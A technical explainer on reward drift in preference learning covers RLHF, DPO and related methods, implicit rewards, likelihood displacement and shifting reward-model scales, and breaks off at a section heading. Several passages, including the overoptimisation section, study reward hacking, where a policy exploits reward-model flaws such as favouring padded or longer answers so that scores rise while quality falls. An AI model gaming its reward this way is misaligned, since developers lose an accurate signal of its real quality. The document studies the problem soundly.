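# Reward drift during policy optimisation and moving decision boundaries in preference learning

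## What does a decision boundary on reward do, and what is reward drift?

Preference learning trains a language model or other agent on human judgements about which of its responses are better. Most methods turn those judgements into a reward, a numerical score for each response, and then adjust the model to make high-reward responses more likely. Some also set a decision boundary, a reward threshold above which the training procedure treats a response as good and below which it treats it as bad. Reward drift is any change during training in the scores that responses receive, or in what a given score indicates about quality. If the scores drift, a fixed threshold that separated good responses from bad ones well at the start of training can sort them badly a few thousand steps later.

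### From comparisons to a reward

The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores each response. Finally, they optimise the language model against those scores. Researchers call the language model being optimised the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

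The preferences usually come as comparisons, since people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. In the prompt, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The resulting record holds the prompt, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$, but no information about how good either answer was.

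Annotators also disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the developers broke each ranking into pairs (nine responses make 36). The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A usable model of preferences therefore has to predict probabilities, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

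$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded pairs, which pushes the winner's score above the loser's. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted only 72.4% of choices by the labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of choices by held-out labellers.

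### The objective and the implicit reward

An imperfect reward model is a risky thing to maximise. As Liu and colleagues point out, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

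The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, measured in nats, and it equals zero when the two distributions coincide. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. For any fixed reward this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

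The ideal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran this formula backwards. If a reward determines an optimal policy, then a policy also determines the reward for which it would be optimal:

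$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In practice nobody can afford to compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. Their method, DPO, puts the remaining log ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model:

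$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. It is zero when the policy and the reference policy give a response the same probability, positive when training has made the response more likely, and negative when training has made it less likely.

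SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference policy. It uses the average log probability per token, where $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

SimPO uses $\beta$ times a response's average log probability as its reward because a model generates text according to its own probabilities, whereas DPO trains a ratio of probabilities. After DPO training, the winner had a higher average log probability than the loser in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO also requires the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by a margin $\gamma$, which enters the loss as $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma)$. SimPO reports that $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 generally worked well. Since a log probability is never positive, a SimPO reward is never positive either. With $\beta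 = 2$, a response whose tokens each have probability one half has a reward of about −1.39.

### Why a score of 0.5 has no absolute meaning

If a reward model scores two answers to the same prompt 0.5 and −1.5, adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap at 2, the predicted preference at 88%, and the training loss unchanged. The same holds if each prompt gets its own constant, replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + C(x)$, so same-prompt comparisons cannot reveal the shift. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. They show that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective. RLHF therefore works well without absolute scores.

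A threshold lacks that protection, because whether a reward of 0.5 falls above or below it depends on $C(x)$, which the data don't determine. The two implicit rewards also differ in what 0.5 means. Under DPO, the response has become more likely than it was under the reference model, while under SimPO no response can score 0.5.

Comparisons have a natural decision boundary at a reward difference of zero. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward learning as binary classification, in which the sign of the reward difference predicts the winner. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't move this boundary, but such a shift becomes a problem when classifying a single response.

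Developers have several ways to supply the missing zero, all of which use something from outside the comparisons. The InstructGPT team added a bias to their reward model so that answers written by their labellers scored 0 on average. This fixes one overall constant, but the comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. Asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts would fix those constants relative to each other, but would still leave one constant for the whole scale undetermined. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only answers to the same prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities when an application such as safety gating needs them.

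Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give perhaps the cleanest answer, which is to count a response as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Any shift $C(x)$ then cancels, because it changes the reference response's score by the same amount. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. A refusal is a poor standard of helpfulness, so there they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores as the reference score. Choosing a refusal or the 85th percentile requires a judgement about what is good enough, which the preference data alone could not have supplied.

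### Where training draws a line anyway

Comparisons between answers are expensive to collect, and much of the useful data does not come in pairs. For example, a company may have thousands of expert answers, each the only answer to its question. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSPO, a method that learns a reward from a small set of comparisons and uses it to score unpaired answers. SSPO labels an unpaired answer as winning if its score is above a threshold and as losing if it is below.

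Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons raise a similar difficulty. A user who clicks thumbs-down on a recipe has rated it bad without comparing it to another recipe. A method that learns from the click therefore needs a threshold to push the recipe's reward below. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses a reference point computed from the KL divergence.

Filtering doesn't always need a decision boundary. If a developer samples sixteen solutions to a problem and keeps the one with the highest score, a ranking is enough. To keep every solution that is good enough, the developer needs a threshold. Lambert describes models that estimate, at each token, the probability that a solution will end in the correct answer. A developer can use them to flag a solution if the estimate falls below a threshold at any token. These models are trained on labels of correct and incorrect, so their scores have an absolute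 meaning, at least initially, unlike Bradley–Terry scores.

Safety limits are the last case. A developer might train a medical assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average score from a separate harm model under a cap. The cap is a decision boundary on the policy's average behaviour. Its value matters because if the harm scores drop by one point for reasons unrelated to harm, the assistant gains a point of unintended slack.

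### Three kinds of drift

Scores can slide in this way for different reasons, and the remedies differ.

The policy's responses can change while the scorer stays frozen. This happens in ordinary RLHF and is partly its purpose, since training makes high-scoring responses more common. Suppose the reference policy's scores on a prompt follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the threshold at 0, the pass rate (the share of responses above the threshold) is 50%. By the formula for the optimal policy, training with $\beta = 1$ moves the whole curve up by 1 and raises the pass rate to 84%. Each individual response keeps its score, but the threshold separates the policy's responses less than before because more of them fall above it.

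The scorer can also change, so that the same text receives a new score. This is unavoidable with an implicit reward, because the policy is the scorer and every training step alters it. DPO normally starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every response initially has an implicit reward of 0 and no threshold can separate the responses. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log probability of a response later falls from −80 to −90, the score of that same response falls from 0 to −1. Separate reward models also change during their training. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), which describes how the ChatGLM models learned from human feedback, reports that the distribution of scores fluctuated substantially during reward-model training, and the developers added a loss term that pulls the scores towards zero.

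Finally, the link between score and quality can change. Reward models often favour longer answers, a problem the ChatGLM developers had to correct for. Early in training, a score of 2 might belong mostly to thorough answers. If the policy then learns that padding earns the same score, a 2 no longer indicates thoroughness, even if the reward model is frozen. If this goes far enough, it becomes overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while the responses get worse. Tang and colleagues saw this pattern in a controlled experiment with DPO and related losses, where the policy's performance first rose and then fell as they varied $\beta$ and the stage of training.

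A single training run can show all of these at once, but they require different checks. A developer can see a shift in the scores by looking at them, and can move the threshold to match. The scores alone are not enough to detect a weakened link between score and quality, which takes new evidence about quality from people or from another measure the policy has not been optimising.

### Two other uses of similar words

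*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) studies drift in what people want. Preferences collected over several years may be out of date because of new information or cultural change. The paper's method, non-stationary DPO, gives the Bradley–Terry reward a time index, $r(x,y,t)$, and multiplies the loss for a comparison made at time $t$ by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 (unrelated to SimPO's margin). With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison from 21 steps ago counts for about 36% as much as one from the previous step. The method outperformed standard DPO on data with drifting preferences and matched it on data without. However, the experiments had to simulate the drift, for instance by switching from one reward model to another partway through labelling a dataset. Time in this method also refers to when people made their judgements,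 whereas reward drift as defined above happens over training steps and would occur even if nobody's preferences changed.

The phrase "reward drift" also has an older, different meaning. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on different preference datasets and found that the models' scores for the same harmlessness data had quite different distributions. They write a learned reward as $r = r^* + \tilde r$, where $r^*$ reflects preferences common to all the datasets and $\tilde r$, the reward drift, reflects what is peculiar to individual datasets. Ordinary training widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses by enlarging both parts, which can produce extreme scores. The paper's method, MORE, reweights the datasets during reward-model training to keep $\tilde r$ small. This drift is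 an error already in the reward model when policy training begins, so it doesn't depend on the policy changing.

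## Why do reward values move while the policy is being trained?

The policy's average score rises during training even when the reward model is frozen. For a single prompt, the size of the rise can be derived from the training objective.

### A frozen reward model

Fix one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. Moving the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term turns the penalised objective into

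$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the reweighted reference policy given earlier and $Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is its normalising constant. Only the last term depends on the policy. It is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, which is why $\pi^*$ is optimal.

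Now write $\lambda=1/\beta$. At $\lambda=0$ the optimal policy is the reference policy, and larger values let it move further away. Differentiating $\log Z$ once with respect to $\lambda$ gives the mean reward under the optimal policy, and differentiating again gives the variance:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log Z=\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r],\qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]=\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r^2]-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]^2=\mathrm{Var}_\lambda[r]$$

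As $\lambda$ grows, the mean reward therefore rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards among the optimal policy's responses. It can't fall, and it stops rising only when every response the policy still produces has the same reward.

The earlier bell-curve (Gaussian) example is one case of a general formula. Suppose the reference policy's scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying their density by $e^{r/\beta}$ and completing the square gives another bell curve with the same standard deviation and a higher mean:

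$$\mu\;\to\;\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

With $\mu=0$, $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the mean reward rises from 0 to 2 and the KL divergence is 2 nats. Halving $\beta$ doubles the rise and quadruples the divergence.

| $\beta$ | New mean score | KL (nats) | Share of reference responses scoring above the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|
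| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 0.003% |

The last column shows a reason to be cautious about the formula. At $\beta=0.25$, the formula assumes that the bell curve still holds for responses that the reference policy produces about once in 32,000 attempts. A developer who fitted the curve to 1,000 samples would probably not have seen any such response.

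The Gaussian formula also fails when scores have a ceiling. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the reference policy is right 10% of the time, the variance is 0.09. At $\beta=0.05$ the formula then predicts a mean of 1.9, which is above the maximum possible reward. The true mean approaches 1, and the variance shrinks towards zero as it does, which stops the drift. Heavy tails cause the opposite problem. If the probability of high scores falls more slowly than exponentially, then in an idealised infinite set of responses $Z$ is infinite and no optimal policy exists. A real model has a length limit, so its number of possible responses is finite, but a few rare ones with extreme scores can still dominate $Z$.

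Scores also drift by different amounts on different prompts. At $\beta=0.5$, the mean rises by 0.5 on a prompt where the reference scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 8 on a prompt where the standard deviation is 2. A single threshold for all prompts would therefore become more outdated on some prompts than on others. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the formula is a guide to the direction and rough size of the drift. It describes only the scores, and does not show whether a score of 2 still indicates the same quality.

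### When the policy is the scorer

Write $\hat r$ for the policy's implicit reward. Its average depends on whose responses one is scoring:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\ge 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)\le 0$$

The average reward starts at zero for both the policy's own responses and fresh samples from the reference policy. As soon as the policy changes, the average rises above zero for its own responses and falls below zero for the reference samples. A threshold set on a stored dataset can therefore be badly placed for on-policy responses.

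In the Gaussian example, the zero point moves. Let $r$ be the underlying reward, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and suppose training reaches the optimum at $\beta=0.5$. Then $\beta\log Z=1$, so the implicit reward of every response is $r-1$. A response with an implicit reward of zero now has $r=1$, which is better than 84% of the reference policy's responses.

Suppose the policy reaches the optimum for $\beta$ by passing through the optimal policies for larger values, $\beta'$. At each stage, the implicit reward is zero for responses with $r=1/(2\beta')$. For a response with $r=0.5$, the implicit reward is positive early in the run, crosses zero when $\beta'$ reaches 1, and finishes at −0.5. A rule that labels responses by the sign of the implicit reward would therefore change this response's label during the run, even though nothing had gone wrong.

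Individual responses can move in less orderly ways. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training step on a pair $(y^+,y^-)$ changes the score of some other response $\bar y$. They assumed that the network's hidden representations (its internal summaries of a text) stay fixed and only the output layer learns. For a separate reward model with a linear output layer, the change is

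$$\Delta r(\bar y)=\eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar y},\,h_{y^+}-h_{y^-}\big\rangle,\qquad g=\sigma\big(r(y^-)-r(y^+)\big)$$

where $h$ is a hidden representation and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The score of $\bar y$ rises if its representation resembles the winner's more than the loser's. Since these representations tend to encode meaning, a paraphrase of the winner should usually rise with it.

The corresponding formula for an implicit reward compares the two texts token by token. Each comparison has a coefficient that is positive when the tokens match and can be negative when they differ, especially when either token would have been plausible in the other's place. Training on a winning response can therefore lower the implicit reward of a response that means the same thing in different words.

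Razin and colleagues tested this on statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four agreeing responses as winners and four disagreeing ones as losers, then trained separate reward models and implicit rewards from four small language models. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models still scored 100%, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so training had moved the implicit rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

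That experiment is small and artificial. Razin and colleagues also ran a more realistic one, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on the chat dataset UltraFeedback. Implicit rewards again did worse on test responses that had been paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, but they did as well or better on mathematics and code. So the failure is specific to changes of wording, but wording does vary between a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled answers.

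### Why both rewards in a pair can fall

DPO's loss depends on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response's reward goes from 0 to 1.5 and the rejected response's from 0 to −1.5, the gap is 3. If they go to −1 and −4 instead, the gap and the loss are the same, but both rewards fall below a threshold at zero. Shifting both log probabilities by the same constant leaves the DPO loss unchanged, which Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. The gradient also shrinks once the gap is large, whatever the individual rewards are, so the loss doesn't push them back up.

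In practice, the probabilities of the winning and losing responses often both fall during training. Researchers call the fall in the winner's probability likelihood displacement. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and found that the average log probabilities of both winners and losers fell on held-out data. They attribute this partly to how similar the two responses often are. In one UltraFeedback pair, both answers say Dan gets a coke out of the cooler, and the winner adds that he is the protagonist. In another, both answers are "Female."

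The invariance explains why the loss permits a fall, but it would permit a joint rise just as well. For the direction one has to look at the gradients, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, do. Let $z_w$ and $z_l$ be the log probabilities of winner and loser, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ their gradients with respect to the model's parameters. Nearly every pairwise method pushes along the same two directions and differs only in the weights $d_w$ and $d_l$ it puts on them. For very small steps,

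$$\dot z_w=d_w\|s_w\|^2-d_l\langle s_w,s_l\rangle,\qquad \dot z_l=d_w\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-d_l\|s_l\|^2$$

The first term for the winner directly raises its log probability. The second is a side effect of pushing the loser down, and it lowers the winner's log probability whenever the two gradients point in similar directions. Under DPO the weights are equal. If both weights are 1, the winner's gradient has length 1, the loser's has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, then the winner's log probability changes at a rate of $1-1.6=-0.6$ and the loser's at $1.6-4=-2.4$. Both fall, and the gap between them grows at a rate of 1.8.

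Chen and colleagues derive the range of weights that avoids this. With $\rho$ as the cosine (assumed positive), the winner doesn't fall and the loser doesn't rise if

$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}$$

They call this interval the disentanglement band. In the example it runs from 1.6 to 2.5, and DPO's ratio of 1 lies below it. Above the band, both log probabilities rise. CPO, a DPO variant with an extra term that favours the winner, sometimes drifted upward in their runs, so downward drift is common but not universal. The band narrows as $\rho$ approaches 1, so it is narrow when the two responses are nearly identical. SimPO's ratio is the loser's token count divided by the winner's, so the winner gets more weight when it is the shorter response.

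Some displacement is expected even when training works perfectly. In the Gaussian example at $\beta=0.5$, the implicit reward at the optimum is $r-1$. If two responses are drawn from the reference policy and the one with the higher $r$ always wins, the winner's average $r$ is 0.56 and the loser's is −0.56, so their average implicit rewards are −0.44 and −1.56. Both are negative at the optimum because the policy has moved its probability to responses better than a typical winner. Under these assumptions, the average winner loses probability whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.89. A drop in a winner's probability is therefore not proof of a fault. A developer has to look at what the policy now writes to find out whether the probability moved to better or worse responses.

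### Three ways to hold the level up

The remedy in *DPO-Shift* is to multiply the loser's implicit reward by a number $f$ slightly below 1, so that the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-f\hat r_l)$. Adding a constant $c$ to both rewards now changes the expression inside the sigmoid by $(1-f)c$, so raising both rewards together slightly lowers the loss. Yang and colleagues show that, for a single step, the winner's reward gains relative to DPO when the gradients of winner and loser point in similar directions. Before any preference training, this held for 71.4% of pairs in the UltraFeedback test set. The drawback is usually a smaller gap between winner and loser.

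With $f=0.95$, the trained model had a perplexity of 4.5 on held-out winning responses, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so the average log probabilities differ by about 1.44 nats per token. For a 100-token response at $\beta=0.1$, that difference would move the implicit reward by more than 14, far beyond any threshold set near zero.

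Gains in quality were much smaller. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations marked out of ten by a language model, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with $f=0.9$, 6.44 with $f=0.95$ and 6.12 with $f=0.5$. For Qwen 2-7B, none of the ten fixed values of $f$ beat DPO's 6.88, but the model scored 7.04 when $f$ was raised gradually from 0.95 to 1. With $f=1.05$, Llama produced unreadable text.

Chen and colleagues adjust the weights instead. Their reward calibration measures the two gradient lengths and rescales the updates so that $d_w/d_l$ equals $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$, the centre of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the worked example the ratio becomes 2. The winner's log probability then rises at about 0.28 and the loser's falls at about 0.57, but the gap grows less than half as fast as under plain DPO. To save computation, they measure gradient lengths only in the output layer or the last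 trainable layers. They smooth the noisy ratios with an exponential moving average. Calibration lengthened the training of Mistral-7B from 11 hours to 11.4.

Calibration seems to help failing runs more than runs that already train properly. On Mistral-7B, the average benchmark score for DPO rose from 24.26 to 36.44 with calibration, but the uncalibrated run had already failed. It scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test where guessing among four options would give about 25%. Methods that had trained properly gained almost nothing, with SimPO going from 36.36 to 36.37. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained 0.48 points, which is small compared with the standard errors on the individual benchmarks.

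Guo and colleagues look for the missing constraint in the DPO loss. They show that this loss, taken over all possible responses, has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each response's log probability according to how often people prefer it to a random alternative. The second uses no preference labels and penalises differences between the implicit rewards of any two responses. Because probabilities must add up to one, fixing the differences between the rewards of all responses also fixes each reward's value. Ordinary DPO applies the second term only to the labelled pairs, so the two rewards in a pair can still rise or fall together.

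No one can sum over all responses, so their method, PRO, lumps every unlabelled response into one "hyper response". Its probability is simply 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. If the regularisation is strong enough, an optimum exists, and at that optimum

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\;\begin{cases}>C & \text{if labelled and favoured}\\ =C & \text{if unlabelled or tied}\\ <C & \text{if labelled and disfavoured}\end{cases}$$

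For unlabelled responses inside the lump, only the total satisfies the middle line. The result amounts to a decision boundary at $\beta\log C$. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so the hyper response normally has almost all the probability under both policies. This makes $C$ close to 1 and puts the boundary close to zero. The result assumes that training can set each response's probability independently, which a neural network can't do. The paraphrase experiment shows how far a real network may deviate.

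Guo and colleagues report that PRO raised the probabilities of preferred responses for every type of feedback they tried. When they trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data at $\beta=0.1$, DPO's responses grew much longer and its win rate fell, while PRO's length and win rate stayed near their first measurements. KTO's average length also rose, from 114 to 236 tokens, and its win rate dropped by 6.6%, even though it doesn't use pairs. On Mistral-7B, with the best $\beta$ for each method, the pairwise version of PRO had a length-controlled win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4% for DPO, but scored slightly lower than DPO on ARC. These comparisons are better evidence of a useful method than the perplexity figures for *DPO-Shift*, since that method is designed to raise the probability of winning responses, which perplexity on those responses measures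 almost directly.

### How far the boundary can turn early in training

A boundary that depends only on reward differences may be much steadier than the reward levels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a bound of this kind for a family of losses that includes DPO, in a setting with two possible one-token responses, such as agreement and disagreement. The boundary is the surface in the space of prompt representations where the model's preference between the two responses flips, not a threshold on a score.

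At the first moment of training every pair has a reward gap of zero and the loss pulls equally hard on all of them. Together they set an initial direction for the boundary. It can turn only once some pairs have become better fitted than others and their pulls begin to differ. The speed of that change depends on the curvature of the loss, and if $D$ is the largest curvature, then

$$\text{angle turned}\le\arcsin\delta\quad\text{for}\quad 0<t\le\frac{\delta\tau}{4\beta^2D},\qquad 0<\delta<1$$

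where $t$ is training time and $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. For DPO, $D=1/4$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the boundary turns by less than 6 degrees up to $t=10\tau$. With the hinge loss of another method, SLiC, the pull stays constant until a gap reaches 1, and the boundary doesn't turn at all within the window.

The assumptions are strong: training follows a continuous path instead of discrete steps, only the last layer learns, and every prompt representation has length 1. Im and Li measured an average length of about 140 in Llama-3.1-8B. In their derivation, the window is inversely proportional to the square of that length, so without rescaling it would be nearly 20,000 times shorter. When they fine-tuned whole models, test accuracy fell with label noise roughly as their theory predicts, but accuracy only indirectly tests the angle. The lemma also doesn't limit how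 far both rewards in a pair can fall together, so although it gives some reason to trust comparisons between responses early in training, it gives no reason to trust a fixed threshold on one response's score.

### New versions of a reward model

Developers sometimes retrain a separate reward model, for instance on comparisons between the policy's latest responses. The new model can rank responses in the same order as the old one but give them different scores. Suppose the old model scored two answers 1.2 and 0.4, and each new score is 1.5 times the old score, minus 2. The answers now score −0.2 and −1.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the first answer was accepted and the second rejected under the old model, but both are rejected under the new one.

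The zero point of the rewards can shift because comparisons don't fix it. The Bradley–Terry model ties the gap between two rewards to the chance that one answer beats the other, but the scale depends on who did the labelling and how long training ran. If the first annotators split 73 to 27 on a pair of answers and a more consistent group splits 80 to 20 on the same pair, the fitted gap grows from 1 to 1.39. On pairs where the labels never conflict, further training can keep widening the gap. Razin and colleagues divided margins by the standard deviation of each model's rewards before comparing them across reward models, to remove arbitrary differences in scale.

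Changing the scale of the scores affects the policy as well as the threshold. The optimal policy depends on $r/\beta$, so multiplying all scores by 1.5 has the same effect on it as cutting $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.33. In the Gaussian example, the policy's mean would then rise to 3 instead of 2, measured on the old scale. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the optimal policy, so a shift in the zero point can make a threshold wrong without changing the policy's behaviour.

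A developer can look for both changes by scoring the same stored responses with the old and new reward models. If one straight line maps the old scores to the new ones, the same line converts the threshold, and in the example 0.5 becomes −1.25. If each prompt has its own shift, no single line fits, and the developer needs a reference response for every prompt. Developers who retrain the reward model during policy training have to repeat this check at every update.

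## Does a given score keep the same meaning as the policy changes?

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons between responses from the starting model or from a mixture of older models, but during policy optimisation it scores the current policy's responses. Statisticians call this change in the mix of responses covariate shift. The right score for any particular response stays the same, but an error that hardly mattered in the old mix can matter a great deal in the new one.

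Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect before any policy training in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. One of these, trained only on stored responses from UltraFeedback, picked the better response in 76.2% of stored pairs but in only 58.7% of pairs sampled from the Pythia-2.8B policy it would be used to train. Part of the drop is probably because the policy's pairs are harder to judge, since two samples from the same model tend to be alike. A reward model trained entirely on the policy's own samples got 66.0% of those pairs right, so perhaps 7 points of the drop come from training on responses that the policy didn't produce.

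### Why high scores attract overestimates

The problem gets worse when developers use the score to choose which responses to keep. Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an error, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average error across all responses is zero, but a response can only score 2 if its error is +1. If a developer keeps only the responses that score 2, each one's score overestimates its quality by 1.

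The same thing happens when quality and error are normally distributed. If both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then on average half of any score is error. The highest-scoring of 100 responses scores about 3.5 on average, and about 1.8 of that is error.

In this example, however, a given score keeps its meaning. Responses that score 2 have an average quality of 1 whether the developer draws them at random or picks each as the best of 100, because the selection uses only the score. The same is true of the ideal KL-regularised policy, which reweights responses using only the score and the prompt. It multiplies the probabilities of equally scored responses to the same prompt by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad responses at that score doesn't change.

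Real neural networks break this rule because an update that favours one padded answer tends to favour other padded answers too, whatever their scores. In the earlier case, padding earns the same score as thoroughness. Suppose that responses scoring 2 initially include three thorough answers of quality 2 for every padded answer of quality 0, so their average quality is 1.5. If training makes the thorough answers twice as common and the padded ones ten times as common, the ratio becomes 6 to 10, and a score of 2 then corresponds to an average quality of 0.75, half what it was before.

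### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the gap between score and quality by using a fixed "gold" reward model instead of people to label comparisons. They trained proxy reward models on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and measured how the gold reward changed. Because the gold model defined quality in this experiment, they could see exactly when raising the proxy score stopped improving quality.

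They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward roughly followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Under best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and is back at its starting level at $d=a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

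In the downward half of the best-of-N curve, the gold reward falls as $N$ increases. Increasing $N$ can only raise the selected proxy scores, so the gold reward couldn't fall if average quality rose with the proxy score everywhere. The fall therefore implies that, on some prompts at least, responses with very high scores are worse on average than responses with moderately high ones. Raising a threshold into that region would make the accepted responses worse.

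### How far a given amount of preference data can take the policy

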